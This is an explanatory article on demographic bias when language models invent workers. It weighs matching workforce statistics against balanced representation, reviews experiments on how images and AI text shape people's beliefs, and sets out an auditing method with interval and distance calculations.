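| Names of physicists (six open models; Barolo and colleagues, 2025) | Authors in the American Physical Society's records | More men and White scholars, fewer Asian ones | The same records |
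| Stories about animals (six models; *Neutrality Bites*, 2026) | None | 41% male, 2% female, the rest without a gender | Stories written by people |
| Pictures of people from history (Google's Gemini, 2024) | Historical facts | Variety that the facts ruled out | Historical facts |
| A person in a coat, with percentages in the prompt (six models; Zhao and colleagues, 2026) | Census figures | Misses in both directions | The stated percentages |

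When models invented workers in English text, the share of women was usually above the base rate. But it was below the base rate for physicists, and very few of the animals they invented were female, so models don't favor women in general.

The audit of 41 jobs shows how much even one study's result can depend on the choice of summary. In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%. The gender a model gave most often was usually the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model it was the real minority. In 20 of those 27, the model made women the majority in a job held mostly by men. For example, all four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of US chefs in the BLS figures for 2023.

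Women were modestly overrepresented on average across the jobs. But van der Linden and colleagues also fitted one curve to all four models, and it put women 6.1 percentage points below their real share at the median job, where they hold about 36% of positions. Separate curves for each model put women above their real share at that job by 10.7 points for GPT-4, 9.1 for DeepSeek and 6.9 for Mistral, and below it by 7.6 points for Gemini. These four results average 4.8 points above the real share, so the negative sign of the pooled estimate deserves little weight.

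The findings on ethnicity also conflict. In the 41-job audit, the share of White workers was on average about 31 percentage points below the BLS figures, and the share of Black workers was 9 points below. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above, and that of Asian workers 12 points above. But Shieh and colleagues found White characters overrepresented in stories from 2023. The two studies used different models and methods. The audit's profiles had an ethnicity field that the model had to fill in, while the stories usually gave only a first name.

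Older and newer models can also differ. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2 made jobs look less segregated by gender than they were. By contrast, the curves for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral showed that these models slightly exaggerated stereotypes.

In most of these cases, the researchers used a reference with good figures available. That is sensible for measurement, but the fact that a figure exists is not a reason for a model to match it.

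### The case for the workforce standard

The best argument for the workforce standard is that people use invented workers as stand-ins for real ones. Designers and product developers already use generated profiles in their research. A supplier of medical gloves, for example, might ask a model for profiles of a thousand nurses and use them to decide how many gloves of each size to make. Men are 12.7% of US registered nurses, so if half of the invented nurses were men, the supplier would make far too many large gloves.

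The standard also limits the developer's discretion, because the BLS figures come from outside the company and anyone can check them. A company that departs from those figures has to choose and defend some other picture of society.

Zheng and colleagues raise the most serious objection to matching the workforce, which is that workforce figures partly record the results of discrimination. A model that repeats these figures in millions of answers presents those results as normal. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that matching the workforce "can naturalize inequities".

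Defenders of matching real-world proportions can reply that describing an imbalance doesn't endorse it, and that people need accurate figures to notice exclusion. The target share of women among engineers would also rise as more women entered the field. This reply works well for a dataset, whose users can see the proportions and ask what caused them, but less well for a single story, whose reader sees neither the proportions nor the history behind them.

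### The case for balance

The case for balance naturally starts with Zheng and colleagues' point that an invented character has no true gender. A novelist can name an engineer without checking employment statistics, and nobody calls the choice an error. If the choice is free, a developer may as well choose examples that do some good. People who see others like themselves in a job may find it easier to imagine doing it, and van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which role models who defied a stereotype increased motivation and confidence.

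The main objection is that balanced examples can mislead people about the world by hiding real gaps. Pay is an example from the same audit. Across the jobs with usable data, men's actual median earnings exceeded women's by a median of $7,592 a year, but the median gap was zero in three of the four models' profiles. Male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, yet these three models gave both the same salary. A student who used the profiles to study pay would see almost no gender gap.

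Supporters of balance can answer that readers don't treat fictional characters as survey data, and that a chatbot can still give the real figures when asked. This is a good defense of balance in stories, but it doesn't help the student with the salary data.

Anyone who hopes that examples will inspire people, or fears that they will mislead them, assumes that examples influence people. If many stories about female engineers can raise a girl's ambitions, they may also raise her estimate of how many engineers are women. But people could feel more welcome in a job without changing their beliefs about who does it, so the two effects need separate tests.

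### What pictures of workers do to viewers

Most of the relevant experiments used image search. In July 2013, women were 11% of the people in Google's top pictures for "CEO", compared with 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

To find out whether such pictures change beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked Americans from an online work platform what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. They mixed the question with others about education, growth and prestige to make its purpose less obvious. The first estimates were quite accurate, with the real shares explaining about 72% of their variation. Two weeks later, the participants saw a page of pictures with a manipulated mix of men and women and then estimated the share again. The results fit this equation:

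second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

For someone whose first estimate for a job was 20%, the predicted second estimate is 25.2% after a page with two women among eight people and 28.7% after a page with six. Tripling the number of women adds only 3.5 points. Even a change from all men to all women would add 7 points, with considerable uncertainty (95% interval of about 2 to 12 points).

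The participants answered immediately after seeing one page, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. The effect might add up with repeated exposure, as cultivation theory, which grew out of research on television, would predict, but this experiment did not test that.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), 130 Americans saw pictures of people in four obscure occupations, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The people pictured for each occupation were either 90% or 50% men. After seeing the evenly split pictures, participants gave more equal estimates of whether a man or a woman would be hired, and were more likely to choose the woman when shown one male and one female candidate. The effect is probably smaller for familiar jobs such as engineer or nurse, because most people already have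 an idea of what those workers look like.

AI-generated pictures can have a similar influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged which of six people, each with a different combination of gender and ethnicity, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing AI images of financial managers and 38.2% afterward.

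These experiments concern beliefs and choices. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues (2021) also examined whether people felt they would belong in a field. They first compared image results with the 2020 workforce. For a field with 50% women, the results contained 42% women, and for a field with 22% people of color, they contained 16%. They then showed people results with different proportions of each group. Both these proportions and the viewers' own gender and race affected their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging. The same page can therefore affect two viewers differently, and an average over all viewers may hide this.

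### Effects of text

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures and text directly. The study recruited 450 Americans, and 423 finished the task. Some participants searched for 22 occupations in either Google Images or Google News and uploaded a picture or written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women.

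People who searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than the control group, but the ratings of people who searched for news text did not differ from the control group's. One likely reason is that text can leave gender out, as in "The doctor administered the test", while a picture of a doctor nearly always suggests a gender. A chatbot's story about an engineer named Maria also suggests a gender, so the result for news text doesn't show that invented characters have no effect.

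Text from a language model can influence judgments of character. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at faces of young White men and women and chose the traits that fitted their first impression. Other people had already rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or women, so these choices gave a baseline measure of each participant's stereotyping. Participants then judged new faces with advice they believed came from an AI.

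Advice that followed gender stereotypes increased stereotyping above the baseline, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. The same happened when GPT-3.5 described each person using traits the researchers had chosen. Unexplained advice that reinforced a stereotype spread more easily than advice that challenged it, so equal amounts of both might not cancel out. But these experiments measured immediate impressions of faces and did not ask about occupations.

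### Leaving the choice open or giving it to the user

If neither standard is clearly right, a model can sometimes avoid choosing by leaving gender out. A safety notice needs only "the engineer". A long story is harder to write this way, and readers may still imagine a man. As the animal stories showed, a model can also leave out most characters' gender and still make nearly all the others male.

A model could also offer alternatives. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't say whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and recommends similar designs for stories, because they make the user decide explicitly. Showing two short sentences takes almost no extra effort, but writing two versions of a long story is wasteful. A novelist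 with twenty minor characters will not want to answer a question about each one, so a model could ask once about the whole cast.

A tool that generates profiles could let customers choose whether the profiles match the workforce, split evenly, or follow the customer's own percentages. It would still need a default for people who never open the settings. Sean Munson, one of Kay's coauthors, hoped that designers of search engines would at least be aware of the consequences and make "conscious choices around them". The same applies to designers who set a chatbot's default.

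Users' choices can also reproduce stereotypes. When Kay and colleagues asked people to choose a picture of a worker for a business presentation, people tended to choose the gender more common in the job, even after the researchers accounted for qualities such as how competent or attractive the worker looked. People also rated whole pages of pictures higher when the gender mix fitted the stereotype, but for a job with 50% women, their ratings of all-male and all-female pages did not differ significantly.

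These ratings come close to showing what people want, but they measured only how well a page matched a search term. Someone who prefers a picture of a man for a presentation about truck drivers may prefer a female truck driver in a bedtime story.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three kinds:

- Descriptive tests ask about the world as it is, for example which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020.
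- Normative tests ask what should happen, for example whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's share of management analysts.
- Correlation tests leave it unspecified whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

The correlation tests suit most occupational prompts that ask for an invented person. Both standards can seem reasonable because a request to invent an engineer leaves open which world the engineer should come from.

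Wang and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions for each of eight topics, four descriptive and four normative. In half of the questions the correct answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. They left out correlation questions as too underspecified. They scored each topic in two ways:

difference awareness = correct answers where the groups differ ÷ all questions where the groups differ

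contextual awareness = correct answers where the groups differ ÷ (those correct answers + questions where the model wrongly treated equal groups differently)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly separates the groups in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 0.75, or 600 ÷ (600 + 200). A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness, even if it looked fair on a test that rewards equal treatment.

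The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. In some cases, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed its answer to neither gender. A developer who adds such an instruction to improve stories could therefore make factual answers worse.

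Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, similarly distinguish objective from subjective questions. Their objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest value for one of 19 US statistics, such as income or life expectancy. Their subjective questions ask for a judgment about individuals. In one, a security guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident. Huang, Yan and colleagues want the model's choices to be spread evenly over the groups, because a group's crime rate is no evidence about a particular person.

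They also proved that accuracy limits how even a set of answers can be. If a is the share of correct answers and k is the number of groups, then:

maximum evenness = −[a × log a + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

With two groups, the maximum is 1 when half of the answers are correct, 0.61 when 85% are, and 0 when all are. This limit applies only within one set of answers. Factual questions about engineers and requests to invent an engineer produce separate sets, so a model can be accurate on the questions and balanced on the requests.

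GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective questions about gender correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. On race, it scored 96.2 for fairness but answered only 54.6% of the objective questions correctly, so its main weakness there was factual knowledge.

However, a model that answered "male" to every question would get a perfect fairness score, because its answers would not change between questions about the highest and lowest values. It would also meet a standard that required only that gender be uncorrelated with occupation.

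The two papers don't settle what to do about an invented engineer. Wang and colleagues say the request is underspecified. Huang and colleagues' rule against applying group statistics to individuals points toward an even split. But they designed the rule to protect real people from unfair judgments, and an invented engineer can't be harmed by one. The rule therefore applies much better to the shoplifting suspects than to fictional characters.

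### Four requests

Separating fact from value is still useful, because it shows how much of an answer the facts determine. This varies considerably across the four requests below.

A user who asks what share of US engineers are women wants a statistic. The answer should give the figure, the year and the definition of "engineer". A figure of 50% would be false, whatever one's view of fair representation. If the model adds an invented engineer as an illustration, that engineer can be of any gender.

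The right mix for a **training dataset** depends on what the data are for. A simulation of the engineering profession should match the profession, but a test of whether a résumé screener treats men and women alike needs about as many women as men. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women. The measured rate would typically fall between about 14% and 26% with 150 women in the test, and between about 16% and 24% with 500.

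One dataset can serve both purposes if its makers record the mix. If the dataset has equal numbers of men and women but the workforce is 15% women, giving each woman a weight of 0.3 (0.15 ÷ 0.50) and each man a weight of 1.7 (0.85 ÷ 0.50) restores the workforce shares. Weights can't correct the content of the profiles, so if a model gives men and women the same salary, the reweighted dataset will still have no pay gap.

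In a children's story, the facts determine very little unless the setting is a real historical one. The child isn't using the story to estimate the makeup of a profession, so the main reason to match the workforce doesn't apply. An even split of girls and boys across many stories is a reasonable default, as long as the girls aren't always the ones who need rescuing. For ethnicity, the population of the place where the story is set is a better guide than equal shares, because equal shares depend on which groups are listed. If a parent asks for a particular kind of hero, the model should write that hero.

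There is little evidence that balanced stories benefit children, because the experiments on gem cutters and character traits tested adults. The main argument for balance in children's stories is that they have no good reason to match the makeup of the workforce.

When a user asks for a list of real experts, the base rate is the gender and ethnic makeup of the pool of qualified candidates, as with any recommendation. But "leading expert" could mean the most cited researcher, the best teacher or the person with the most practical experience. Choosing among these is partly a value judgment, so a model should state which criterion it used.

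Suppose 200 people meet the criterion and 40 of them are women. A list of ten drawn without regard to gender would include two women on average. A model could give a conference organizer a list with five women and still be accurate, since 40 qualify. If only three women met the criterion, a list with five would have to include someone unqualified or invented, so the model should offer the three and explain why there are no more.

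## How to test a model against either standard

An auditor can test a model against both the workforce standard and the balance standard with the same set of answers. Whether the model passes depends on several choices, and an auditor who makes them after seeing the answers can easily favor one result without meaning to. The steps below are therefore in the order an auditor should take them.

This section uses one invented example throughout. An auditor sends a chatbot 200 separate requests for an engineer who works in the United States, and 156 of the engineers in the replies, or 78%, are women.

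### Fix the request and the standard

Before querying the model, the auditor writes down the request, how people use the answers, and the standard, including a target number and a tolerance. For the engineers, the workforce standard might be 15% women and the balance standard 50%, with any share within five percentage points of the target counting as a match.

Whether a model's answers match the target can depend on which standard is used. Zheng and colleagues tested six models on six jobs in 12 countries, with 30 answers for each version of a prompt. Some prompts told the model to state the character's ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers measured how far each set of answers was from the country's population, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced the population shares with equal shares for every group and changed nothing else. This changed the scores by an average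 of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. With three different cutoffs for a match, between 13% and 40% of the sets switched between match and mismatch, in both directions.

### Choose the country, the year and the workers

The base rate depends on the occupational category, as the different figures for engineers showed. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, which studied OLMo 3, used the broad group with 19.3% women for "engineer". For "entrepreneur", it used "managers, all other" because no closer category was available. Against 19.3%, the gap for the 200 engineers is 59 points instead of 63, so the model still fails.

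The auditor also has to decide whether to count everyone in the occupation or only new entrants. If the request is for a newly qualified engineer, new entrants are the better reference. Suppose women make up 24% of new entrants but 15% of the whole workforce. A model that made 24% of its engineers women would match the entrants but exceed the workforce by nine points. Graduation figures can stand in for entrants, although some graduates take other jobs. Using entrants for every request, even when no career stage is mentioned, would move the target toward the profession's likely future. The auditor should state this value choice in advance.

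Most of the audits described so far used American figures. Konstantina Timoleon's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *A Tale as Old as Time* (2025), instead compared commercial and open models with Swiss labor statistics. According to Gadhia and colleagues, it found a skew toward women when the prompt left gender open, which suggests that the surplus of women in English-language audits does not come only from using American figures. An auditor who uses national statistics should name the country in the prompt, because otherwise a mismatch may only mean that the model was describing workers in another country.

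Ethnicity is harder to compare across countries because each census has its own categories, and some have no suitable ones. Zheng and colleagues found usable population figures for sex in all 12 countries but for ethnicity in only five. The meaning of equal shares also depends on the categories. South Africa's 2022 census classed 81.7% of the population as Black African, 8.3% as Coloured, 7.3% as White and 2.8% as Indian or Asian. With equal shares, only 25% of characters would be Black African, and White characters would be more than three times as common as White people are in the population.

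### Write several wordings

The wording of a test sentence can push a model's answers toward one gender whatever the job. Yuen Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, noticed that models often associated active phrases, such as "gave me suggestions", with men. If an auditor used such a phrase only for engineers and a different one only for nurses, the phrases could cause part of the difference between the model's answers about the two jobs.

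To prevent this, the researchers took 20 mostly female and 20 mostly male jobs from the BLS figures and combined each job with all 50 prompts they wrote. Half of the prompts asked for the worker's gender outright. In the other half, such as a request to talk about the last time the model met a firefighter, a pronoun revealed the gender. The researchers then averaged the probabilities over all 50 prompts.

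The published version of the paper covers ten small open models. The two kinds of question often gave different results. The table shows the probability of a female answer for the mostly female jobs, in which women held 89.2% of positions on average.

| Percent female | Asked for the gender | Gender shown by a pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.9 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 59.2 |
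| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.3 | 86.2 |

Gemma 2 9B nearly meets the workforce standard for these jobs on direct questions and misses it by 25 points on indirect ones. The difference between direct and indirect results varies from model to model, so no single correction would convert one into the other.

The measured effect of instruction tuning can depend on the test. Yuen Chen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models usually portrayed mostly female jobs as more female than their base versions did. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), which tested five Llama-based models for gender and country bias together, found the least bias in the instruction-tuned ones, and found that the language of the prompt significantly affected the results.

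The language of a prompt can matter more than its wording. In a trial run with one DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues sent matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women were 68.4% of the characters in English and 43.2% in Chinese. Switching between a neutral and a "realistic" wording in the same language changed the mix much less.

For the engineers, the auditor could write ten wordings of the prompt and send each one 20 times. All ten should leave out details that could affect the gender in the model's answer, such as a university degree, unless the audit is about those details. The temperature should stay the same throughout, or match the setting users get.

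### Use a realistic task

Short tests are easy to run, but they may not predict what a model does in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a short test with three longer tasks, using 40 jobs. The short test gave the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measured how likely it was to continue with a male or a female word. The longer tasks asked the model to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a persona of a worker who uses an AI product, and a simple paragraph for people learning English.

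They scored every test in three ways, where m is men's share of the answers for a job and f is women's share:

- skew = average of (m − f) over all jobs
- neutrality = average of |m − f| over all jobs, ignoring the sign of each difference
- stereotype = average of (share of the job's majority gender − share of the other gender) over all jobs

The researchers then ranked seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families by each score. The rankings from the short test and the longer tasks had an average correlation of 0.12, ranging from −0.39 to 0.57. The longer tasks also correlated weakly with each other, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18 when GPT-4 and Mixtral were included. Someone who used the short test to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of nine comparisons with the longer tasks, no better than picking at random.

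Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently. But the study gives no reason to trust a short test as a substitute for a realistic one. In additional tests of the Llama 2 models, changing the wording altered the short test's results more than those of any longer task. An auditor who cares about bedtime stories should therefore test bedtime stories, and shouldn't assume the result applies to personas.

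### Send one request per chat

Asking for ten engineers at once is faster than asking for one engineer ten times, but it lets the model balance the list as it writes, as models probably did in the batches of 24 stories. Even if each list is well balanced, the first entries can be skewed across lists. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that values within a batch were sometimes reasonably close to uniformly distributed, but that the first and second values were not when compared across many batches. Similarly, 20 lists of ten engineers could each contain five women and still all begin with a man called James. Someone who asks for a single engineer might then usually get James.

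Lists can also distort how a person's attributes are correlated. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026), two models predicted the survey answers of 2,000 Europeans from short profiles, with either one or ten people per request. With ten, the distributions of individual answers were closer to the real ones, but the correlations between answers were less accurate. The average strength of these correlations was 0.19 among the real people. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.36 with one person per request and 0.46 with ten. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.60.

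Another experiment showed that earlier answers can cause such changes. Robinson gave the models nine people's body mass index and daily sitting time and had them generate a tenth person's. Across the tenth people Qwen generated, the correlation between the two measures was 0.96 when listed people with a higher body mass index sat more, and −0.67 when the same values were re-paired so that they sat less.

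The profiles already stated each person's sex, so these experiments don't show which gender a model would choose. But they suggest that when a model invents workers, such as a list of engineers, it could get the share of women right and still exaggerate the link between gender and salary.

If users normally ask for lists, as they do when they want experts recommended, the auditor should test lists. But 20 lists of ten people should count as 20 observations, not 200, because the model's choices within a list depend on each other.

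### Label the answers and calculate the interval

The auditor then labels each answer and checks the labels, since mislabeled names can change the result by several points. The auditor counts answers without a usable label separately. Suppose the auditor had sent 220 requests and 20 answers gave no gender. Women would be 78% of the 200 people whose gender was given. If the other 20 were all men, women would be 71% of the total. If they were all women, women would be 80% of the total. Zheng and colleagues calculated similar best and worst cases for their unlabeled answers.

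The 95% interval for a share p from n separate chats is approximately p plus or minus this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 156 women in 200 chats, the share is 78% and the margin is 5.7 points, so the interval runs from about 72% to 84%. The base rate of 15% and an even split both lie far outside it, so the model fails both standards.

It is easier to show that a model fails a standard than that it passes. If 20 chats produced four women, the interval would run from about 2% to 38%. That range includes 15%, but also 5% and 35%, so it doesn't establish a match. A stricter rule is to pass a model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The table shows the margin for different numbers of chats.

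| Separate chats | Margin if 15% are women | Margin if 50% are women |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |

With a tolerance of five points, 200 chats are barely enough to confirm a share of 15% and too few to confirm an even split. A thousand chats are enough for a model to pass even if it is slightly off target. The formula fails when every answer is the same. If none of the 200 engineers were women, it would give a margin of zero, yet a model with a true share of 1.5% women would produce that result about one time in 20.

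The formula also ignores differences between wordings. Suppose five of the ten wordings each gave 19 women in 20 chats, and the other five gave 12 or 13. The total is still 156, but treating the ten wordings as a sample of all the ways to ask widens the interval to about 65% to 91%. The model still fails both standards, but if its result were closer to a target, it might no longer be clear whether it fails.

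An audit of many jobs will also produce false alarms. If a model matched the workforce perfectly in 40 jobs, about two of the 95% intervals would miss the base rate by chance.

### Measure ethnicity with total variation distance

Gender has two shares in the labor statistics, so one gap describes the whole difference. For several ethnic groups, total variation distance combines the gaps:

total variation distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the target shares)

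It equals the share of answers that would have to switch groups to reach the target. Halving the sum avoids counting each switch twice, once for the group that loses an answer and once for the group that gains it. With two genders, the formula gives the ordinary gap, here 63 points.

The table uses invented shares for the model and the workforce because the ethnic groups in the BLS figures overlap. The population column uses the 2020 census figures that Zheng and colleagues list for non-overlapping groups, rescaled to the four groups in the table.

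| Percent of engineers | Model | Workforce (invented) | US population | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 68 | 61.2 | 25 |
| Asian | 30 | 16 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Hispanic | 35 | 10 | 19.8 | 25 |
| Black | 5 | 6 | 12.7 | 25 |
| Distance from the model | | 39 | 39 | 20 |

For the workforce, the differences are 38, 14, 25 and 1 percentage points. The distance is half their sum, 39 points, so 78 of the 200 engineers would have to change groups. For equal shares, the differences are 5, 5, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 20 points, or 40 engineers.

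The total distance from the workforce is the same as from the population, but the gaps for individual groups differ. Black engineers are one point below their share of the workforce and almost eight points below their share of the population. The gap for Asian engineers is 14 points in one comparison and 24 in the other. An auditor should publish the gap for each group along with the total.

The distance also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. If the auditor counted White and Hispanic engineers as one group, the distance from the workforce would fall from 39 to 14, because the shortage of White engineers would partly cancel the surplus of Hispanic ones.

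Chance alone produces some distance, since absolute differences can't be negative. A model that matched the invented workforce exactly would still have an average distance of about 4 points in a sample of 200 chats and 10 points in a sample of 30. The auditor can estimate the distance due to chance by simulating many samples from the target. Zheng and colleagues did this for their own distance measure and found that models matching the target exactly would score about 0.03. The six models they tested scored between 0.51 and 0.61.

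### Passes that mislead

Opposite errors in different jobs can cancel out in both the average deviation and the skew. The imaginary model that exaggerated stereotypes had an average deviation of zero. Similarly, if a model makes every worker a man in 20 jobs and a woman in 20 others, its skew is zero, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible value.

Real results can have the same problem. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had ChatGPT write about 30 stories for each of 66 jobs, and 66% of the main characters were women. Some jobs that people associate with men, especially blue-collar ones, stayed male in the stories. Others, including doctors and scientists, became strongly female, so the overall figure of 66% describes neither group.

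The neutrality score fits only the balance standard. The 200 engineers have a score of 0.56 (the difference between 78% and 22%). A model that matched the base rate of 15% would get a worse score, 0.70, despite meeting the workforce standard. The average absolute error per job suits that standard better.

Balanced totals for gender and ethnicity can also hide an imbalance in how the two combine. If 50 of 100 engineers are women and 50 are Asian, both totals are even, but all of the Asian engineers could be women. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* found that biases involving gender and country together persisted even in models that were balanced on each separately.

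Finally, a model can produce the right number of women but describe them differently from men, as Mickel and colleagues found. The best way to test for this is to state the gender in the prompt and compare the texts. Gadhia and colleagues did this with OLMo 3. After every stage of post-training, its narratives about men were much more varied in content than the base model's. Its narratives about women were only slightly more varied than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and not significantly more varied after the two later stages.

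### What to publish

Zheng and colleagues archived their reference figures with sources and retrieval dates, the prompt they used for labeling, and a list of every combination of country, job and format that they kept or dropped. An audit of occupational prompts should publish at least:

- the exact model version, the dates of the chats, the temperature and any system prompt
- every wording, in every language
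- the standard, the tolerance and the reasons for both, with proof that the auditor chose them before seeing the answers
- the reference figures, with their country, year and occupational category
- the number of separate chats for each job and wording, including refusals and answers without a usable label
- the labeling rules and their error rates
- the result for each job, group and wording, with intervals
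- the answers themselves, so that someone who prefers the other standard can test it without running the audit again
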